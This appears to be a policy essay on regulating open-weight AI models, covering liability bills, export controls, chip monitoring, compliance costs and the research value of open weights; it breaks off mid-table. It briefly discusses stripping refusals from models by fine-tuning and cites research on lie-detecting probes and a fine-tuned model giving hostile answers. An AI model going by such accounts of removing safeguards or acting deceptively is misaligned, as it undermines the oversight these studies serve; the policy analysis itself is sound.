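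Two American bills, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would create grounds to sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. An operator need not be the developer, so a person who set up an open-weight agent might have to pay for a break-in it carried out. Victims would still have to find out who was running the agent, which Hugging Face couldn't do in July until OpenAI came forward.

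Rules could also apply to buyers. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a confidential national register of frontier models, with penalties for commercial buyers who fail to check that a model is on it. She compares this with employers' duty to check that a new employee is allowed to work. To register a model, developers would have to disclose facts about its training, testing and known risks, but they would not have to meet any particular safety standard. If the government found a serious danger, it could suspend a model's registration, and businesses would have to stop buying the model.

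This could give foreign publishers who want American customers a reason to cooperate. It would work best for models that businesses use through a paid service, where software could check the registration each time. For a downloaded model, the buyer would need to know whether a renamed and fine-tuned version counts as the registered one, and an attacker would not check at all.

In principle, a model's licence covers everyone who downloads it, but normally only the owner of the rights can enforce it. The owner first has to discover the breach, identify the user and find a court that can act. It also isn't settled whether copyright protects model weights. A company with a public product is likely to comply, but breaching a licence adds little risk for someone who is already committing a more serious crime.

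The EU's exemption for open-source models also limits what publishers can put in a licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model would lose the exemption even if only companies with very many users needed a special licence. Safety terms are acceptable if they reasonably restrict uses that pose a significant risk and don't unfairly target particular users. A publisher can forbid weapons work without losing the exemption, though it can't see whether anyone complies.

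### Criminal law on harmful use

Criminal law can cover individuals without regulating the model, and much of it already exists. Breaking into a company's computers is a crime whether the intruder wrote the code or asked Kimi to write it. Newer proposals would fill gaps where AI makes an old harm easier. For example, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill against impersonating people with computer-generated likenesses. In January 2026, the Senate also passed a bill that would let victims sue people who knowingly make or distribute sexual deepfakes of them.

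These laws don't need a capability threshold and don't restrict ordinary users. However, police usually learn of an offence after the damage is done, which is tolerable for fraud but not for a pandemic. The law on biological weapons therefore applies before an attack. US federal law makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to attempt to do so, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. It excludes protective work, genuine research and other peaceful purposes.

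A law can also target a modified model by its purpose. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, made it an offence to possess or supply a model made or adapted to generate images of child sexual abuse. The offence covered only the few image models built for this purpose. The government later added a way to authorise developers and child-safety organisations to test whether models could produce such images, because testing might otherwise have been illegal.

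This approach is harder to apply to frontier risks. A model adapted to produce abusive images has an obvious illegal purpose, but a model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, and inspecting its weights won't reveal which of them trained it.

### Proposals that would reach individuals

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a broad AI policy framework that proposes a SAFE AI Act. The act would create a process, led by the federal standards agency NIST, to test and verify AI models. It would also prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring. A separate Senate bill with the same short name, the Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026, has the stated purpose of banning certain models from federal use, according to AIP.

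The words "meant to" suggest a test of purpose, which would matter a lot to small actors. A general fine-tuning program can remove safeguards but isn't meant to. A script that its author advertises for stripping refusals out of Qwen probably is. A fine-tuned model that no longer refuses is less clear, because it lacks a control rather than bypassing one. Crowell & Moring's description doesn't specify whose purpose counts, which matters when one person writes a tool for testing and another uses it for crime.

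The description mentions no exception for researchers either. A ban without one would be counterproductive, since OpenAI's study of gpt-oss and O'Brien and colleagues' work on filtering both depended on attacking a model's defences. There is a precedent in American copyright law, which prohibits tools designed primarily to break the digital locks on films and other works but makes exceptions for encryption research and security testing. Researchers have long complained that those exceptions are narrow and uncertain, so a new law would need clearer ones.

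The Sanders-Casar bill goes much further and would ban any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligence, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from September 2026. It would also pause development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place. Companies that tried to violate or circumvent the bans would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

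According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, certain company decision-makers and "unaffiliated individuals who recklessly violate the law" could go to prison. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious and unjustified risk and going ahead anyway. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that someone wanted to build superintelligence, but an honest and reasonable mistake shouldn't be enough for a conviction.

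How this would affect a hobbyist depends on the definition of superintelligence. The one-page summary includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the system must exceed human performance across most domains. A prosecutor could argue that some existing models already meet the summary's definition, but the press release's definition is much harder to meet. Both also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity.

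The bill's wording on easy modification matters most for open weights, because a publisher could break the law by releasing a model that became dangerous only after someone else fine-tuned it. Tom's Guide reports that the ban also covers acquiring and distributing prohibited systems, so downloading one or keeping a copy online might be a crime. Neither the summary nor the press release mentions an exception for independent researchers, though the bill would let companies seek authorisation for advanced models that aren't superintelligence.

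The bill is unlikely to become law soon. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it faced long odds, and it will lapse with the current Congress in early January unless both chambers pass it. Crowell & Moring reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a related bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. As described, it would cover fewer people than the Sanders bill, and its penalties wouldn't apply to a hobbyist who did either with a downloaded model.

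### Published code and weights as speech

Americans who publish code or weights may have a constitutional defence against some of these rules. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require permission before someone publishes. Requiring a licence to publish model weights looks much like a prior restraint. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it, which could include posting it on the internet.

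In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had broken the export rules, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. MIT Press had by then published PGP's source code as a book, which people could legally take abroad. The rules treated code on paper differently from the same code on a disk, partly because a computer could run the disk version immediately.

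Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics, sued for the right to publish an encryption program and his explanation of it. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled two to one that the export licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held in Junger v. Daley that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it didn't rule out regulating what the code does.

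The objection is strongest for research papers, training methods and fine-tuning scripts, which people write for other people to read. A law against software that bypasses AI safety controls could cover all of these if Congress drafted it badly. The objection is weaker for weights. Hadfield points out that a computer produces the software inside an AI model through trial and error, and that humans can't currently interpret it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights would fill 2.8 billion pages at 1,000 numbers to a page, and nobody would learn how to build a model by reading them.

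Weights can still have value as communication. Researchers study them to find out how models work, and publishing them lets others check a developer's claims. A judge might compare them to a scientific dataset rather than a machine. But the Bernstein panel limited its reasoning to source code that programmers can read, and expressly declined to decide whether all software is protected.

Even if weights are speech, the government can sometimes regulate their effects. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted DeCSS, a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The judges accepted that the code was speech but found that the law targeted what the code did, not the ideas it expressed. They asked whether the rule served a substantial government interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

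The encryption controls also did little to keep strong encryption from people abroad, because foreigners could publish it too. Open-weight rules would have the same weakness. The controls pushed companies into shipping weak versions for export, and in 2015 researchers showed that many websites still supported this weak encryption and that attackers could exploit it. The comparison is less useful on harm, because encryption mainly protects its users and no copy of PGP could have helped someone cause a pandemic. If tests showed that a particular model could, the government would have a much stronger interest in restricting it than it had in restricting encryption in the 1990s. A court might well accept a ban on publishing that model and still strike down a law requiring a licence for every fine-tuned copy of Qwen.

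## Whether private computing power can be monitored

Rules for publishers and hosts don't cover the copies of a model that people already have. Monitoring hardware might make it possible to regulate those copies, because nobody can train or run a model without chips. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, sell and plug in, so they are harder to hide than a file of weights, which someone can copy to a disk in a few hours.

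Few companies can make AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan produces most of the world's supply. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, the United States, Europe and Japan account for 89% of the value added in the equipment used to make chips, which gives their governments influence over who gets advanced ones.

Large clusters are also hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022 that researchers often use as a unit of computing power, draws up to 700 watts. A cluster of 100,000 can therefore draw up to 70 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 50,000 to 60,000 American homes use. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes big data centres as an attractive point of control because they are easy to detect and belong to a few companies.

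Small clusters don't stand out in this way. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, similar to a fast home charger for an electric car.

### What sixteen chips can do

An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40% of that peak, sixteen of them perform:

16 × 0.4 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^23 operations a year

Sixteen AI chips would need about 500 years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American laws. Finishing in one year would take about 8,000 chips, costing roughly $250 million at 2025 prices. A regulator who could find every cluster of several thousand chips would therefore detect almost anyone training at that scale, without inspecting homes.

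But the same sixteen chips can do a great deal with a model that somebody else has trained.

| Task | Operations | Time on 16 H100s at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model above the American threshold | 10^26 | 500 years |
| Repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 29 years |
| Do the start-up's month of fine-tuning from the previous section | 8.3 × 10^21 | 15 days |
| Fine-tune Kimi K3.1 Pro on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens | 6 × 10^17 | Under 2 minutes |
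| Generate a million tokens with Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 × 10^17 | About half a minute |

The last two times are too short. Chips usually run well below 40% of peak when they generate text, and K3.1 Pro's compressed weights take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the 1.28 terabytes of memory on sixteen H100s. Even so, these tasks need hundreds of millions of times less computation than the American threshold. Monitoring that catches frontier training will miss both the removal of a model's safeguards and the model's later use. Detecting either would require monitoring individual chips, including the gaming cards that run smaller models.

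### Who reports and what they can see

Governments and companies currently use four kinds of check, none of which shows what a chip is computing.

| Check | Who reports | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Data centres, to their chip suppliers | Who rents large amounts of computing power, and who owns them | Small customers, customers from unrestricted countries, and anyone who owns their chips |
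| Cluster reporting | Data-centre operators | Imports of chips and use of electricity | Small clusters and undeclared ones |
| Location checks | Software on the operator's servers | Which chips are where | Chips without the software |
| Export licences | Sellers | Buyer, destination and quantity | Smuggled chips and those already sold |

### Renting chips abroad

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. As demand for these rentals grew, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). An October 2023 rule restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't expressly mention renting.

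The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim rule on rentals of computing power on 16 November 2026. It took effect three days later and is open for public comment until 19 January. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo.

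"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with its numerical precision. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, these chips would perform about 9 × 10^24 operations a year. They would need more than a decade to reach 10^26 operations, but only about seven months to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5. A Chinese developer could therefore train a strong open model on rented chips without triggering the rule, if the data centre had no other restricted customers.

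The rule makes suppliers responsible for much of the checking. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The law firm adds that the rule applies beyond the direct customer, so it would cover a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese one.

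Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two further provisions that make evasion harder. The rule applies even if a data centre starts serving restricted customers only after it receives the chips, and it adds together linked data centres that share work. But a customer could rent 700 chips from each of two unrelated companies and connect the two sets itself. BIS might consider these data centres linked, though the operators might not know about each other.

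Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February to get a licence. BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, but Morrison Foerster calls that claim contestable. Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt if the company files a notice.

The rule changes very little for small actors. A hobbyist in Ohio can still rent eight chips, and nobody has to ask what they are for. A cloud company could choose to ask, but it would struggle to tell a hospital's fine-tuning from an attacker's without reading the data, and many customers rent private machines so that nobody else can read their data.

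### Export licences and smuggled chips

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports listing the parties, their ultimate parent companies, the destination, the product and the quantity.

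A licence shows where a chip is supposed to go. Gomes cites a US Justice Department case in which a network used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 each, $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 H100s. That many chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 19 months, so even frontier-scale training could escape a system that relies on paperwork. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that restricted Nvidia B300 chips were recently found in a data centre used by China Telecom.

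The government also grants exceptions. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips going to China and began reviewing applications case by case. By 11 May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the H200, the main Nvidia chip in question. How much these controls limit Chinese developers depends on trade policy as well as smuggling.

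### Reporting clusters and locating chips

Mandatory reporting of large clusters is rare. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Such figures could reveal a data centre with far more chips than its known customers need, but not an office with sixteen chips.

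Nvidia announced on 30 November that it will require non-American "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns*, the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia will also keep inspecting sites in person after delivery.

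EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tracking system uses data from the servers and the delay in communications. The delay limits how far away a chip can be, because signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, it can't be more than about 200 kilometres away. A chip in Hong Kong, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip. A slow answer doesn't show that a chip is far away, since the network might be busy. The check also works only if the chip itself answers, not another machine imitating it.

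The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far. Those chips probably make up no more than 2% of the world's AI computing power, which Epoch AI put at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for neoclouds that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers want to add to the annual defence bill, would legally require location checks on export-controlled chips. Both the Act and Nvidia's programme aim to stop smuggling, so a chip in an authorised place can still run any model its owner likes.

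### Training over the internet

All of these checks are easier when training happens in one large building. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that in ordinary training, each chip works on part of the data and then shares its results with the others, often several times a second. Very fast cables make this possible inside a data centre. If volunteers could do the same over home internet connections, no single site would be large enough to notice.

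Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek V3 by the simple method over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years. The model has 671 billion weights, and its training involved about 235,000 updates. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each update would take about eight days to share.

Researchers have found ways for computers to share less data during training. With a method called DiLoCo, each computer trains alone for up to 500 steps before it shares anything, which would cut the 5,000 years to about ten. Sending each number in 8 bits instead of 32 would cut that to about two and a half years. Computers can also skip sending the least important changes, or keep training while they send data.

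These savings make training less efficient. With DiLoCo, going from one group of chips to eight wastes about a third of the computation. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need six times as many operations as a data centre to get the same result. Nobody has tested all of the methods together at scale, but Epoch AI expects that internet speeds won't be the main obstacle.

The larger problem is finding enough chips. When Epoch AI published its analysis, the largest runs training a model from scratch over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of the largest frontier runs. One of them, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, produced a model with 10 billion weights that performed about as well as a conventionally trained model using similar computing power.

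Training runs spread across the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI compared them with two other networks to estimate how long this growth could last. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could at its peak have completed a run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Bitcoin's network represents around $30 billion of equipment, and AI equipment of the same value could support a run of 3 × 10^27 operations. Epoch AI concluded that internet-wide runs could grow another 50- to 5,000-fold but were unlikely to catch up with frontier runs this decade.

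But a run below the frontier can still matter to a regulator. Multiplying the largest run by Epoch AI's range gives 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^27 operations, and the upper figure is well above the American threshold. The EU's threshold is lower, at 10^25, and the largest network Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, could reach it in about four months at its late-2025 speed.

A system that monitored only large data centres would have a serious gap if developers could train models across thousands of strangers' computers. So far, the organisers of such projects have been publicly identifiable companies, because they have to advertise for participants. Authorities could regulate an organiser based in their own country instead of looking for every participant. A secret project would have to find chips without recruiting publicly, so it would probably stay much smaller.

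Large companies also split training between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run across a dozen data centres spread over thousands of kilometres. Such a run is less of a problem for monitoring, since each site would still use hundreds of megawatts.

### A proposal for much lower limits

Some people think that monitoring only frontier-scale training would set the limit far too high. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed alternative in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects AI much smarter than humans to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades, until researchers know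 how to build such systems safely.

| Activity | Limit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of models from before the agreement | 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Any training run, including fine-tuning | 10^22 operations | Needs approval from inspectors |
| Unmonitored chips in one cluster | 16 H100-equivalents, or 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory | The chips must be in a declared facility |

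The ban on large training runs starts at a hundredth of the American threshold. It would have prevented the training of DeepSeek V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues chose this limit because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

Scher and colleagues' other reason is that training becomes more efficient. They assume efficiency triples each year, which would shrink the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored from sixteen chips today to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. To avoid this, they would also ban research that makes general AI models more capable.

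The argument is consistent, but it depends on a very high estimate of the danger. Someone who thinks frontier models mainly create risks of misuse would have much less reason to accept a ban lasting decades. Much misuse would also still be possible under the draft, because people could keep running the open models that already exist. Scher and colleagues accept that preventing this isn't feasible, and say that controlling a model's use would take more invasive measures than controlling its training.

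The chip limit fits the main ban reasonably well. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, assuming faster 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of peak speed. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40%, the times would be 18 days and five years. The limit on further training is easier to break, because under Scher and colleagues' assumptions an unmonitored cluster could pass 10^23 operations in about ten weeks.

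### Privacy and enforcement

The draft agreement would affect small actors much more than any current law does. If the start-up in the earlier example fine-tuned its model for 37 days instead of 30, it would pass 10^22 operations. It would then have to report the run in advance and provide all its training code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present to give written approval. But if it used only its own eight chips, nobody would be monitoring them.

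Scher and colleagues answer several objections to their plan:

- **Hobbyists:** sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many, and nobody would cross the limit by accident with a few old games consoles.
- **Confidential data:** inspectors could look at training data only under supervision and with a record of their access, and couldn't take storage devices away.
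- **Authoritarianism:** a company that built a controllable superintelligence could give a few people unrivalled power, which they consider a greater danger than inspections. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict nuclear research.
- **Ownership:** companies could keep their chips, although owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a large data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers do.

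The reply about hobbyists is convincing for people who own a gaming card, but weaker for university departments and start-ups, which might well own a few dozen chips. The memory limit also matters more than it seems, because even the compressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro wouldn't fit within it. Anyone who wanted to run the largest open models entirely on AI chips would have to use a monitored facility, although the draft is mainly about training.

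The safeguards for confidential data don't fully resolve the privacy objection either. A hospital might accept supervised access by its own regulator but not by a foreign government's officials. The comparison with superintelligence will persuade only people who think a halt is needed to prevent it. Others will compare the inspections with ordinary life today, which makes the draft look much worse.

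Independent researchers would probably lose most from the research ban, because it would apply to ideas as well as equipment. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Governments would check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they would keep the ban as narrow as possible. Someone would still have to decide which papers it covers.

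Enforcement becomes harder as clusters get smaller. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and say detection may become quite difficult below 100. They set their limit at sixteen partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce, though they think eight might eventually be necessary. Authorities would look for the remaining chips using sales records, interviews with technicians and, where they suspected concealment, police investigations.

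The draft counts chips as one cluster if their owners network them to work together, so it would cover volunteer training. Governments would only have to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of loose chips, without keeping a register of every buyer. This protects privacy but could let someone assemble a cluster piece by piece. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for the agreement, and propose starting with transparency measures.

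### Controlling weights or controlling chips

Governments could instead try to control the movement of weights, but this works poorly for published weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in January 2025, set controls on model weights only for certain advanced closed models. BIS never enforced these controls, and the November 2026 rule formally removed them.

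In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its closed models Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers. The next day, according to Lawfare, Z.AI released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download. The order worked only because Anthropic still controlled access to its models.

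Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints, and that chips and chipmaking equipment are better targets than published files. Just Security similarly thinks that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose real costs and delays, but it doubts that they can determine which country leads in AI.

Chip controls can indirectly affect hobbyists who depend on models from Moonshot and Z.AI. With fewer chips, these companies might publish weaker models or publish them later. The delay might be modest, since about 750 H100s could repeat Kimi K2.5's training in seven months. Controls on new chips also don't affect models people have already downloaded.

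Gomes proposes moving control from the weights to the hardware for a different reason: he thinks restricting open models would push people towards unmonitored services and smuggled chips, and would hurt countries that can't train their own. He cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, and the chips used for AI in 30 of those countries. For the others, a downloaded model may be the only practical way to have an AI system they control.

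Gomes would instead leave weights available and build safeguards into the chips. A chip could keep a tamper-resistant record of its work and give an inspector proof that the record is genuine, a process called attestation. It could also limit the computation it performs for work that lacks such proof. Gomes would combine this with safety tests, legal liability and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, because he doesn't think any one of these measures would be enough.

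Scher and colleagues also hope for better chips, because inspectors could then check them remotely. They would use the technology to stop large training runs, whereas Gomes would use it to make open models safer. Stopping large runs is much easier, because they use many chips for weeks, which a simple count of operations could reveal. Removing a model's safeguards takes minutes, and a count of operations can't distinguish it from harmless fine-tuning. To tell them apart, the chip would have to examine the data or test the resulting model.

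The technology also isn't ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could resist secret cheating by a capable state. Replacing chips already in use would take longer, though they think owners could retrofit them in one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Gomes recognises that old hardware and civil liberties are problems for his plan. A gaming card bought today will have no such controls, and its owner can use it for years to run whatever small models people publish.

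## What narrow and broad rules cost

A company that spends billions of dollars a year on AI can easily afford a safety framework and an audit, but a small team usually can't. Limits on open weights also take material away from researchers, and any rule can change who builds AI and where.

### Estimates of the compliance bill

Most published figures are forecasts, and many come from people with a stake in the answer. In September 2024, BIS proposed that companies report very large training runs and computing clusters every quarter. It estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that the rule would apply to no more than 15 companies and require 5,000 hours of work a year in total. If 15 companies shared that work equally, each would spend 333 hours a year on it, or about two months of one person's time.

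Trade groups told BIS that this was far too low. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, collected their objections for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He also quotes the head of a firm that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, who predicted that each company could pay $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At 333 hours a year, even the lower figure is over $1,700 an hour, so she must have expected far more work than BIS did.

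Rinehart got his own estimates by asking three chatbots, whose answers ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he did the same for an early version of New York's RAISE Act and got 1,070 to 2,810 hours, falling to 280 to 1,600 in later years. These estimates are weak evidence because chatbots have no experience running a compliance office. But Rinehart opposed the bill, and even his method gave a burden of roughly one full-time employee.

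Audits cost more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of leading developers, gives rough estimates of $300,000–600,000 for a basic audit, $1 million or more for one lasting several months, and several million dollars a year for continuous access. It recommends the basic audit for every frontier developer and, soon, the several-month audit for the most advanced ones.

The Future Society, a think tank that favours binding rules, found the costs of compliance negligible in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It estimated that complying with a strict draft of the Act would cost about €820,000 for a model trained with 10^24 operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26. Those sums were 1.34% and 0.07% of the investment needed to build each model. The compliance cost rose by about 70% while the investment rose 33-fold, so the smaller developer would pay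 a much larger share.

That investment includes buying the chips, which a developer can reuse. At the rental price from earlier sections, the final training run for the smaller model would cost only about $1.4 million, and compliance would add more than 50% to that. The Future Society's percentages are therefore reassuring for companies with their own data centres, but not for a small developer that rents chips.

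Larger figures often measure something other than the cost of complying with a frontier safety law. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports the German statistical office's estimate of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, which is for a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants. The trade group CCIA claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the total depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

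### The Illinois audit

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audits are annual, start in 2028 and apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. These developers also pay assessments that help fund the regime, as they do in New York, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

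CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes the director of a start-up lobby calling the audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. The law as signed would require such a firm to buy an audit only if its revenue exceeded $500 million.

NetChoice, which represents large internet companies, makes a better objection in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026). It says frontier audits have no recognised standards or certified auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions a first set of standards for evaluators, but considers its two most thorough audit levels very difficult or infeasible today. Illinois asks for much less. According to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the auditor only checks whether a developer followed its own published framework. That makes the audit feasible, but a company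 with a vague framework could pass it easily.

### One bill, two budgets

Suppose a rule requires a safety framework, incident reports and a basic audit. The framework and reports take 2,000 hours at $150 an hour, and the audit costs $450,000, the middle of the range above. The rule applies both to a developer with revenue of $10 billion a year and to a team of five that spends $750,000 a year on salaries and $250,000 on computing.

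| | Cost | Share of the company's revenue | Share of the team's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and reports | $300,000 | 0.003% | 30% |
| Basic audit | $450,000 | 0.0045% | 45% |
| Total | $750,000 | 0.0075% | 75% |

The large company earns back the cost of compliance in about 40 minutes. Even if it also bought continuous auditing for $5 million a year, its total compliance cost would be only about 0.05% of revenue. The small team would have to spend as much on compliance as on its entire staff, so it would close or stop publishing models.

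Financial audits show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office found that public companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth over $1 billion.

A broad rule doesn't have to impose the full cost on everyone. A ten-hour form would cost the team only $1,500. But filling one in for each of the 170,000 Qwen derivatives, nearly all of them harmless, would take 1.7 million hours, or 340 times what BIS expected its whole reporting rule to take.

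ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) adds that reporting duties may not suit open-source projects, which don't fit traditional models of ownership. ITIF is a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, but the problem is real, because when dozens of volunteers improve a model, it isn't obvious who should sign the report.

### What researchers gain from open weights

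Anyone can check a developer's claims about an open model, repeat someone else's experiment on an unchanged copy, and study how the model's internal workings produce its behaviour, which is called interpretability.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much this access helps. In one experiment they trained small networks, called probes, to detect when four open models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba were lying. They varied how much of the model each probe could access, its number of training examples and its size. Access to one internal layer helped most, while more examples and larger probes helped modestly. More access didn't always help with kinds of lies that weren't in the probe's training data.

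The value of access to a model's internals depended on the audit. Such access mattered less than more queries and larger probes for estimating whether a simple classifier treated two groups differently, but it was decisive for detecting whether a developer had replaced the model's real answer. An auditor can therefore sometimes accept more queries in place of the weights, but this works worst when the auditor has reason to distrust the company.

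Researchers can do some deep research on closed models too. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure code through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. On selected questions that had nothing to do with code, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. Anna Soligo and colleagues later studied this behaviour in an open Qwen model. They found a pattern of internal activity behind it and could suppress the behaviour by removing the pattern, which they could not have done through the paid service.

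| Study | What it needed | Could controlled access have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues, lie detection | Internal activity of four companies' models | Yes, if all four companies had agreed |
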